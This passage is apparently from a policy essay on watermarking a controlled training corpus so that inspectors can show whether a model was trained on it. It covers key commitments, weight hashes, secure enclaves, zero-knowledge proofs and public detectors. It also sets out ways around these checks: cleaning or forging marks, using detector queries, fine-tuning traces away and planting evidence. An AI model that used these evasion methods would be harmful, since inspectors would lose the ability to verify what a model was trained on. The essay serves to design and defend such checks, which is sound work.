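After seeing the prompts, the owner could also program its service to answer them the way a model would if it had not been trained on the marked data.

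### Committing to the key in advance

A *commitment* lets the authority prove later that it chose its key before anyone received the documents. The authority puts the key and a long random number together through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly use to recover it. It publishes the code before releasing the documents and keeps the key and random number secret. If it later reveals them, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one. The authority can't substitute another key, because finding a second input that gives the same code would take impossibly long.

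The random number matters when the secret has few possible values. The Heritage Pie was one of 6.25 million possible pies, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them within seconds. Without the random number, a trainer could find the pie whose code matched the published one.

The commitment mainly protects the trainer. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accusing an innocent model. An inspector with the model's answers on file could try ten million keys overnight and would find about ten that seem to prove guilt. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, prevent this in their scheme for marking computer chip layouts. They accept a claim only if the key matches a time-stamped commitment that the owner registered before releasing the layout.

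An inspector who has committed to the key could still adjust the rest of the test afterwards. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns networks that process graphs, recommends also committing to the carriers, the detector, the threshold, the method for calculating chance results and the rule for combining several keys. If several parties make valid claims to the same model, the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

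A guilty trainer could use counterfeit triggers to make a conflicting claim and cast doubt on the inspector's. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) used a neural network to make such triggers for backdoor marks in image datasets. They looked different from the owners' triggers, but models reacted to both in the same way, and across six marking methods the statistical evidence for the counterfeits was at least as strong. The authority's commitment answers this challenge if the trainer made the counterfeits after the corpus circulated.

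However, a commitment shows when the authority chose its key but doesn't show whether it chose fairly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes how a dishonest claimant can prepare evidence, commit to it, time-stamp it and still falsely claim ownership of somebody else's model. An authority could likewise commit to a supposedly invented fact that it knows innocent models will learn from other sources. The parties could avoid this by generating the key together. The authority would commit to one random number, another government would then publish a second, and a fixed program would turn the two into the key. Neither could steer the result, and the key would stay secret because the authority would keep its number secret.

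There is little practical experience with commitments to marks in training data. In *SIGIL*, the framework for court disputes mentioned at the start, the owner puts the marks in sealed escrow, but Weinberg (2026) ran all 36,000 trials in a simulator and trained no model.

### Spending one key per inspection

With a commitment alone, the authority still has to reveal its key to prove a finding, but it can use many keys and reveal only one at a time. Suppose the authority draws 20 keys, publishes a commitment to each and uses each to mark a different 1,000 of the 20,000 documents. The inspector uses key 1 for the first inspection and then publishes it. Every trainer can then recognise those 1,000 documents and drop or rewrite them, but the other 19,000 still carry secret marks. After ten inspections, half the documents are exposed.

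Dividing the corpus weakens each test. Suppose a green list that covered every document would give a *z* of 30. Evidence grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so one key's share of the documents gives

$$z = \frac{30}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 6.7$$

This is still strong evidence. The real loss would probably be greater, because a model also learns a key's preference less well when it sees less text marked with that key. Using one key per document is much better than mixing the keys within each document so that each key decides one token in 20. With mixed keys, the inspector could test every key on the whole corpus, but the excess of green tokens for each key would be 20 times smaller, and *z* would be only 1.5.

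The authority also has to fix the order of the keys in advance. If the inspector could try all 20 on one model and report the best result, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate per key would produce a false positive for about 18% of innocent models. Gesny and Giboulot argue that working with many keys is not trivial for image marks either, since a company that finds an unlabelled picture doesn't know which key to trust.

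If each test revealed a key to the trainer, the key would soon reach other trainers and could not be used again. Ten trainers who each released two models a year would then use up 20 keys within a year. If the inspector could test models without showing anyone the queries, only disputed accusations would use up keys, and 20 might last for decades.

Separate keys also don't hide a form the marks share. If the inspector reveals one random string in the last line of a document, the trainer knows where to look for the others. Green lists are better in this respect, because one key gives no information about which words are on another key's list.

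The authority could go further and derive a different key for each document from one master key, much as Kahng and Liu do for the stages of chip design. Revealing one derived key would expose neither the master key nor the other derived keys. But with 20,000 unrelated green lists, the model would have no common preference to learn. The inspector would have to rely on the model's memory of particular passages, which rewriting the documents would defeat.

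### Fixing the model first

A trainer who learns the key before handing over its model can weaken the trace with further training. The trainer should therefore publish a hash of the model's weights before the inspector reveals anything, and both sides should run the test on the model that matches the hash. The rank test also requires this order, because its false-positive rate holds only if the trainer built the model without knowing which string the authority drew. The hash also protects the trainer from an inspector who tests the wrong model or an altered copy.

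The hash can't show that the trainer's public service runs the same model. A noncompliant trainer could register a clean model and offer customers another. The inspector would have to compare the two, for example by sending both the same harmless prompts and checking that the answers match.

Trainers can also commit to how they trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed protocols by which a trainer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. As part of this, the trainer commits to its random seed before training. In ZkAudit, a later system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trainer commits to both the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for further calculations on the committed data.

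Such proofs would help innocent trainers most. *Training Witnesses* (2026) says that statistical tests can usually show only that a trainer used certain data, and proposes a method that can also show that a trainer didn't. It adds that some existing cryptographic proofs of training work only for tiny networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and takes far more computation.

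### Testing on neutral ground

The two sides could instead give their secrets to a referee, who would run the test and announce the result. The authority would supply the key and the marked documents, and the trainer would supply the weights. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, treats a trusted third party as one of several arrangements, along with trusting the model's owner or the test's owner. A referee prevents both leaks, since the trainer sees neither the key nor the queries. But rival governments may not agree on anyone they both trust, and one dishonest employee could copy a 256-bit key by hand.

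Trask and colleagues largely replace the referee with hardware. A *secure enclave* is a computing environment in which the chip encrypts the memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running inside, so each side can check that it is the version they agreed to. Both sides then upload their secrets over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall results, and shuts down.

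In their pilot, the enclave held Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They also ran it with questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content. An earlier trial in 2024 used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

The pilot's design seems to suit marks in training data well, though the pilot didn't involve them. The software could check the key against the authority's commitment and the weights against the trainer's hash, then release only a verdict. The inspector would have access to the model's probabilities, which make the tests more sensitive. Where the method has to stay secret, as with random strings, each side can hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave lets those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.

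The guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not conspiring, and on the manufacturer protecting the secrets it builds into its chips. Two companies may find that acceptable, but two states may not if one of them could put pressure on the manufacturer.

### Detectors that anyone can run

An authority could avoid the question of whom to trust by publishing a detector that everyone could use to check the evidence. This is risky for marks in documents because, as Deng and colleagues warn, a trainer could keep editing a document until the detector no longer found the mark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) estimates that for a computer program with 10 to 30 places to change, the number of queries this takes grows only in proportion to the number of places. Hiding the key doesn't prevent this, because the trainer needs only the detector's yes-or-no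 answers.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector helps an attacker. They tried to remove a green-list watermark from chatbot texts averaging 360 tokens, and to forge one in answers written by people. The detection threshold wrongly flagged one unwatermarked text in a thousand. The results below are for attackers who rephrased the texts.

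| What the attacker gets from the detector | Watermark removed | Watermark forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes or no | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 100.0% | 78.6% |

A public detector gives an attacker little help in removing most of these watermarks, because ordinary rephrasing already removes them. But it makes forgery much easier if it scores every token. A detector that reports a p-value leaks almost as much information, because the attacker can change one token and see how the p-value moves.

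Milis and colleagues suggest splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one. A forger who uses that detector raises the public score more than the private one, so the provider can recognise the forgery by the gap between them. But a careful forger can limit the gap. In the worst case they report, nearly all the forged texts fooled the public detector and 44.7% also passed the provider's private checks.

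The controlled corpus could use the same split, with the public half as a label for compliant trainers and the private half as the hidden mark. But ordinary rewriting weakens both halves equally, so it creates no imbalance. A trainer who rewrote every document that the public detector flagged would also damage the hidden mark. Milis and colleagues studied only the text that a watermarked model writes and did not train other models on it.

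Limiting the number of queries may not be enough either. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) studies AI-generated images whose mark depends on one long-term secret. An attacker who prepared all the queries in advance could work out that secret from the answers, and could get around the limits by dividing the queries among many accounts. Lee and Chang add a fresh secret for every image, which the long-term secret conceals. They prove that an attacker with this kind of access then does no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. This matters in practice because Google already lets the public use its SynthID watermark detector, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text.

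A detector that tests models reveals much less about the mark than one that tests documents. If an inspector announces only whether a finished model shows the trace, the trainer learns one bit per inspection and has to train a model to get it. But a short fine-tuning run takes little compute, so an inspector who tested any model on request would let a trainer try one cleaning method after another.

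### Proof without disclosure

With a public-key watermark, the owner inserts the mark with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The known versions for text are not practical. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that hides a digital signature in the text, which takes about 1,000 tokens. The marked text had an average perplexity of 1,885, compared with 5.1 for unmarked text, and the model solved none of the problems in a standard programming test. A model trained on such text would also have to reproduce a whole signature for the check to work.

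A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Duan and colleagues use one to show that an operator ran its detector correctly. They express the steps of detection (mapping tokens, generating the random numbers, comparing and adding up) as mathematical constraints, and the operator proves that it knows a secret key that satisfies them all. Anyone can check the proof without learning the key.

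Luan and colleagues solve the related problem of how an organisation can test a confidential text for a watermark without showing it to the company that holds the key. The company first publishes a signed record that commits it to the key and fixes the statistical test. The organisation then disguises each short sequence of tokens from its text and sends it to the company. The company calculates whether the sequence is green without being able to read it, and proves that it used the committed key. The organisation counts the green sequences and can show the record to a reviewer later. In tests with a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the method detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts.

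The drawback for an inspector is that the person asking learns the colour of every sequence they query. A noncompliant trainer with the controlled corpus could query 50 tokens from each document, enough to recognise the strong green-list marks described earlier. That comes to a million queries, or about two minutes of computing at the speed Luan and colleagues measured. A trainer could also use the answers to forge marked text. If half of all tokens are green and a forger checks up to four candidates at each position, about 94% of the chosen tokens will be green, and a 200-token text will take about 375 queries.

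Both methods test existing text, but the inspector has to test a model. This is harder because the inspector holds the secret key and the trainer holds the secret weights, and whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof normally has to know all the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how an owner could prove a model's score on a private benchmark while publishing only a hash of the questions, but in that case the owner knows both the model and the questions.

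The trainer and the inspector could perhaps split a green-list test. Under supervision, the trainer would run the committed model on the marked documents and record its top prediction at every position. The inspector would then prove that, under the committed key, more of these predictions are green than chance would explain. The key would stay secret, and the calculation would be similar to the one that Duan and colleagues prove, though over far more tokens. Someone would still have to check that the trainer recorded the predictions honestly. A test for a secret string can't be split this way, because the trainer would have to run the model on the string and would then see it.

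### When the key holder plants the evidence

The remedies stop most of the ways a dishonest inspector can cheat. A commitment prevents the inspector from choosing a key to fit the model, and a hash of the weights prevents switching models. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs make it hard to misreport a result. None of these measures stops someone with the key from planting marks in data that an innocent trainer will collect.

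Marked text on ordinary web pages can make an innocent trainer's model test positive. If the key holder plants that text, every check will succeed, because the commitment is genuine and the model does show the trace. Luan and colleagues accept this limit for chatbot text, writing that a positive result counts as evidence only if the holder confines the key to its declared use. That is a lot to assume in an agreement between rival states.

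The authority can make planting harder by dividing the key into shares, so that, for example, three of five governments have to cooperate to use it. Officials from all five could watch the program mark the corpus. These measures protect trainers only if no single official ever holds the whole key, and they also slow honest inspections.

A trainer's best defence is probably its own records. If it committed to its training data before the accusation, it could search the data for the mark and show that the marked text came from ordinary web pages. But the search needs the key, so if the test keeps the key secret, the trainer can't look for an innocent explanation. An enclave could search the committed data instead and report only where the matching documents came from. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* recommends that auditors consider training records,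 licences and release dates together with the watermark, and call the result inconclusive if they conflict.

The inspector can also use the mark only as a lead and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. One possibility is to get the model to recite a long passage from a controlled document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* regards this as sound evidence and estimates the false-positive rate as

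$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible outputs}}$$

If each of the 50 tokens in a passage were equally likely to be either of two options, there would be about 10¹⁵ plausible outputs. An inspector who tried 1,000 prompts would wrongly accuse an innocent model about once in a trillion tests.

An inspector who can get the model to recite an unmarked passage from the controlled corpus doesn't have to disclose the mark. This evidence also protects the trainer, because anyone who wanted to plant the passage would have to publish part of the corpus. But the passage would still be dangerous, so the inspector could show it only to a few cleared experts, and a model that trained on the corpus only once may not be able to recite any of it.

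## Should the marking scheme be public?

Governments that use marks to enforce an agreement have to decide how much to tell the trainers it covers. They could describe the marking method and the test in full, announce only that the documents carry marks, or say nothing. In each case the keys stay secret, except any that the inspector reveals to prove a finding.

### Secret methods leak, and outsiders guess them

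One argument for publishing the method is that it will leak anyway. This is the worry behind Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is realistic when so many people are involved. Suppose 60 people know the method, including programmers, marking staff and inspectors from several governments, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that it stays secret for ten years is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If only three people have access to a key, and each has the same yearly chance of leaking it, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The authority needs secrets that last this long because a leaked copy keeps its marks permanently and a trainer can use it at any time.

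Outsiders can also guess a method. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models would put an invisible watermark in the text they write, but at first it didn't explain how. TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one* guessed that a secret key would influence Claude's choice between suitable words, and that the text would contain no hidden characters. Two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirmed both points. TechRadar was wrong to expect something like a green list, since Anthropic says it changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between words.

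*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outsiders can identify an undisclosed watermarking scheme in a chatbot's answers with a few queries. The controlled corpus gives a trainer less to go on, because a collection of documents doesn't answer queries. But researchers have developed only a limited number of ways to mark text, so the trainer's guess would probably be close. An authority might keep its method secret for a few years, but it would be unwise to count on longer.

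### Flaws that outsiders find

Publishing the method also lets people outside the authority look for flaws. This is how outsiders found several of the weaknesses described earlier, such as the lack of a random draw in copyright traps and a backdoor mark that led to false accusations. An authority that used that backdoor mark in secret might never have noticed its mistakes, because it would have assumed the accused trainers were guilty.

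Publishing a marking scheme doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it, though. Of the recent word-choice marks, only LexiMark has a reported check for stealth, and its own designers ran it.

The authority could instead hire testers and swear them to secrecy. That would catch some flaws, but a government that distrusts the authority would have little reason to trust its testers, and each tester could leak the method.

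### The SDMI challenge

In 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) challenged outside researchers to defeat its audio watermarks without telling them how the watermarks worked. Deng and colleagues, citing a 2001 account by Craver, Felten and others, report that SDMI gave the researchers access to a detector that imitated one inside a music player. The researchers had no unmarked recordings, but they could submit recordings and see the detector's results. That was often enough to evade detection, even when the detector was complex.

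Outsiders defeated these watermarks even though the method was secret. But they had a detector to practise on, so the case doesn't show whether they would have succeeded with the recordings alone. Deng and colleagues use the case mainly to argue against public detectors.

A noncompliant trainer is in a similar position in some ways, since it has marked documents and may have neither the originals nor a description of the method. The main difference is that an inspector can keep the detector private, which leaves the trainer little to test its filters against. SDMI could hardly have kept its detector from customers, because a music player that checks recordings must contain one.

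The trainer also has a harder time judging the damage from an attack than someone who attacks a marked recording. Anyone can listen to the recording afterward and decide whether it still sounds right, but experts would need a long time to check that 20,000 technical reports still contain the correct temperatures and quantities. However, a mark in a document can fail without any attack, because it has to survive cleaning and then leave a trace in a model, while a mark in a recording only has to survive in the recording.

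SDMI is therefore better evidence about how to test a marking scheme than about whether marks in training data can work. Deng and colleagues report the argument that public detectors make research more transparent and let everyone test schemes in the same way. An authority could get much of this benefit from a practice corpus. The authority would mark harmless documents with the real method and practice keys, publish them with a detector, and invite outsiders to clean them. The inspector would then test models trained on the cleaned text. The real keys and detector would stay private.

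### What an accused trainer can check

A trainer facing penalties must be able to contest the evidence. As the previous section explained, commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the key during a dispute, but they all require the two sides to agree on the test. An accused government that knows nothing about the method can't tell whether the inspector calculated the p-value correctly, or whether a harmless source could have produced the same result.

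Anthropic's watermark shows why someone accused on the basis of a mark needs to know what it covers. A detected watermark means only that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, and Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Someone accused of passing off a chatbot's essay as her own could reply that she wrote it in Spanish and had Claude translate it. She could not make that defence if Anthropic had not said what its mark covers. A trainer likewise needs to know what sort of mark the inspector found before it can search its records for an innocent source.

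This argument requires disclosing the method only to the parties. The authority could show it to each member government under a promise of confidentiality. But the accused party might be the trainer who broke the rules, and an agreement that covered every major developer would reveal the method to everyone it was meant to be hidden from. Confidentiality would then mainly keep the method from independent researchers.

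### What compliant trainers need

Honest developers need to recognise the documents they must exclude, and people sometimes defend public marks for this reason. A public label, such as a canary string, meets that need without making the whole marking method public. A developer searching for the string doesn't need to know that some documents also contain invented facts or slightly unusual word choices.

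The label needs to be publicized, because a string like BIG-bench's works only if trainers know about it. An authority should send the string to every developer covered by the agreement, as well as printing it in the documents.

### Marks that work only while nobody looks

The first argument for secrecy is that a trainer can remove some marks once it looks for them. These include random strings, hidden characters and the gibberish texts of the *Winter Soldier* experiment. Meeus and colleagues warned that publishing their work on copyright traps "would make it easier for malevolent model developers to evade" later measures for detecting training data.

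They published anyway, and promised to release the model, its training data and the traps. Their worry turned out to be reasonable, because in 2025 the researchers who invented the Heritage Pie published a filter that finds traps but misses invented facts. An authority reading the literature would have learned to use invented facts instead of traps, but a trainer would also have learned how to filter out the traps.

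Publishing the scheme can also make marks less effective against trainers who aren't trying to hide anything. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that free tools for stripping marks appeared within hours of the providers' watermarking rollout in August 2026. One removes file metadata and hidden characters and rewrites text. If developers add such tools to their routine cleaning, a careless trainer could strip marks without meaning to.

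However, the tool is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems. Its makers attacked several kinds of mark at once, including hidden characters, which Anthropic says it doesn't use, so they evidently didn't need to know which method a company had chosen. A noncompliant trainer that suspects the corpus is marked can do the same. A mark that works only if nobody looks for it therefore protects the corpus only from trainers that suspect nothing. To stop the others, the authority would have to hide the existence of the marks as well as the method, which is hard to do under an agreement that provides for inspections.

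### Telling the trainer which filter to build

A stronger argument for secrecy is that publishing the method helps a noncompliant trainer who already knows that marks exist. Carmona and colleagues found that every existing watermark they compared failed against an attacker who read its published design and then chose how to attack it.

Filtering out marks damages the documents, so a trainer who knows the marking method can clean the corpus with less damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three kinds of hidden mark, that each needs its own filter, and that each filter destroys 30% of the corpus's remaining value. If the authority used only one kind, a trainer who knows which can run one filter and keep 70% of the value, while a trainer who doesn't know has to run all three and keeps about 34%. In this example, keeping the method secret roughly halves the value left after filtering.

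The authority can get the same benefit without a secret method. It could publish all three methods and use the key to pick one at random for each document. The trainer would know the methods but not which one each document got, so it would still have to run all three filters on everything. The uncertainty would come from the key, which the authority has to protect anyway, so a leaked manual would matter little.

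This weakens each test, as splitting the corpus among several keys does. A green list that gave a *z* of 30 over the whole corpus would give about 17 over a third of it. The authority could accept that for the controlled corpus, but perhaps not for a small collection.

Some designs also lose little when their details become public. Carmona and colleagues propose a watermark that switches between four green lists according to the grammar of the previous sentence, and only the lists are secret. A forger who knew the general design got past the detector in 30% of attempts on one model. The rate rose to 33% when the forger had the exact rule for switching lists, and to 56% when the forger had the lists. These figures are for forgery, though, and a trainer who only wants to remove a mark usually doesn't need to learn the lists.

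### What Google and Anthropic published

Companies that mark their chatbots' text have faced a similar choice. Google's and Anthropic's own pages show a smaller difference between the two than reports in the summer of 2026 suggested. Those reports contrasted Google, which had made its method public, with Anthropic, which had not.

In October 2024, Mullins announced in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* that Google was adding SynthID Text, its text watermark, to a set of tools for developers of any language model. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) quoted DeepMind's Kohli as saying developers could "introduce their own private key". In *SynthID*, Google links to a paper describing the method and to working code, but tells developers to store their settings, including the keys, securely and privately, because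 others could otherwise copy the watermark. Developers can keep the detector to themselves, answer queries with it or let people download it.

Anthropic soon explained its watermark, saying on 14 August 2026 that it used a version of the same SynthID method with its own key. Three days later, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* reported that the company had not published the technical implementation. Carmona and colleagues likewise say that the versions Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public, although both companies have explained how their watermarks work. InfoQ describes Claude's mark as a green list, which conflicts with Anthropic's account, so the missing details leave room for confusion.

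In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises more technical guidance and offers detection in a private preview. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations can apply for access. So both companies use a public method with a secret key, and they differ mainly in how much of the implementation they have published.

An authority shouldn't simply copy this arrangement, because the companies are solving an easier problem. They want to label ordinary chatbot text, partly to comply with European law, and Google says that SynthID Text is "not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries" from causing harm. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's answer to remove the mark only gets an unlabelled answer, whereas a trainer who removes the marks from the controlled corpus gets the knowledge that the agreement was supposed to withhold.

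An inspector needs a mark that other models pick up from training data, but a company wants one that they can't pick up, because a model that learned Claude's watermark could write text that people would blame on Claude. Carmona and colleagues trained copies of two models on 10,000 texts carrying the SynthID mark, then had them write new 200-token texts. The SynthID detector flagged 5% of one model's texts and 9% of the other's, at a setting that also flags about 5% of unmarked text. When they used a mark that favours the same words everywhere, its detector flagged 97% and 100%.

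The SynthID result is good news for Google but discouraging for an inspector. A test on the marked documents themselves might still find evidence that a model trained on them. But the mark that models learned best was also the simplest, and a trainer who knows about it can look for it by counting words. An authority therefore loses more by publishing its method than Google did.

### A public label, public methods and secret keys

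Most of these arguments concern different parts of the scheme, so the authority can publish some parts and keep others secret. It would publish the label, the fact that every document also carries a hidden mark, the list of marking methods, the test with its threshold, and commitments to the keys. It would keep secret the unmarked originals, the contents of any invented facts, and the keys, which also determine which method is used on each document.

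The entries below compare this mixed scheme with its rivals. They are judgments based on the experiments described earlier.

| Scheme | Compliant trainer | Careless trainer | Noncompliant trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public label only | Drops every copy that still has the label | Model may recite the label, which is weak evidence | Deletes the label and leaves no trace |
| Secret method and keys, no label | Can't recognise the documents, and can't check an accusation | Tests positive if the marks survive ordinary cleaning | Has to guess which filters to use, but can dispute a secret test |
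| One public method, secret keys, no label | Can't recognise the documents, but can check an accusation | Tests positive if the marks survive ordinary cleaning | Knows which filter to use |
| Public label, several public methods, secret keys | Drops labelled copies, and can check an accusation | May test positive on the label, a hidden mark or both | Deletes the label, then has to run every filter and accept the damage |

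The mixed scheme does best or ties for best with each trainer, but it has drawbacks. The label helps a noncompliant trainer find leaked copies with a text search. The authority also has to apply several methods well, such as inventing details that don't endanger licensed readers.

An inspector can learn more by testing for both the label and the hidden mark. If a model recites the label but shows no hidden mark, it may have learned the label only from a web page that discusses it. If it shows both, the trainer probably used the marked documents without checking for either. If it shows only the hidden mark, either the trainer or ordinary deduplication removed the label.

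An authority could also add a secret mark, such as a set of random strings. The inspector could use a hit on this mark as a lead and then look for evidence that the accused could check. But if member governments found out, they would have good reason to wonder what else the authority had left out of the published scheme.

### When the threat of detection deters

Uncertainty about the marks might stop some trainers from using the corpus at all. For a trainer who weighs the average outcomes, deterrence works if

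$$pF > G$$

where *p* is the chance that the inspector detects the violation and can prove it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the trainer gains from the corpus. European law gives an idea of the size of *F*. According to Free Press Journal, breaking its rules on marking AI output can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would face up to €300 million. If the same fine applied to use of the controlled corpus and *p* were 10%, it would deter the company from a gain of less than €30 million.

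Cleaning the data reduces both the chance of detection and the trainer's gain, so the penalty has to deter a trainer who picks the best way of cleaning. The example below assumes, as before, that each filter destroys 30% of the corpus's value. It also assumes that the full corpus is worth €100 million to the trainer, and the chances of detection are invented.

| How the authority marked the corpus | What the trainer does | Gain left (€ million) | Chance of detection | Penalty needed (€ million) |
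|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | No cleaning | 100 | 90% | 111 |
| One known method | Runs the matching filter | 70 | 5% | 1,400 |
| Three methods, assigned by key | Runs one filter | 70 | 80% | 88 |
| Three methods, assigned by key | Runs all three filters | 34 | 5% | 680 |

The fine of €300 million would deter a trainer who does no cleaning, but not one who cleans well. Assigning the methods by key roughly halves the penalty needed to deter the second trainer, from €1,400 million to €680 million. The detection rate after cleaning is still only 5%, but the penalty falls because a thoroughly cleaned corpus is worth less.

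False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a trainer who obeys the rules has a chance *q* of being punished anyway, breaking them adds only *p* − *q* to the risk, and the condition becomes

$$(p - q)F > G$$

If *q* is 1%, the penalty needed in the last row rises from €680 million to €850 million, so a test that innocent trainers can check and contest also helps deter guilty ones.

A careless trainer gains little from using the corpus, so *G* is mainly the cost of checking for it. The public label reduces that to the cost of a text search, so even a small chance of a modest fine should be enough to make the trainer check.

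Keeping *p*, the chance of detection, uncertain is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. A trainer who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 20% expects the same average penalty as one who knows it is 10%. The uncertainty helps only if the decision-makers fear the worst case, as officials who would be blamed personally might. The effect also wears off if others hear that violators got away with it. Marks can deter only trainers who know about them, so even an authority that wants to keep its methods secret has a reason to announce that the marks exist.

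The condition is hardest to meet when the trainer is a government that wants a weapon. *G* may then be very large, and *F* depends on whether other governments are willing to impose sanctions. They are more likely to do so if their own experts can check the finding, and the experts can check it only if they know how the test works.
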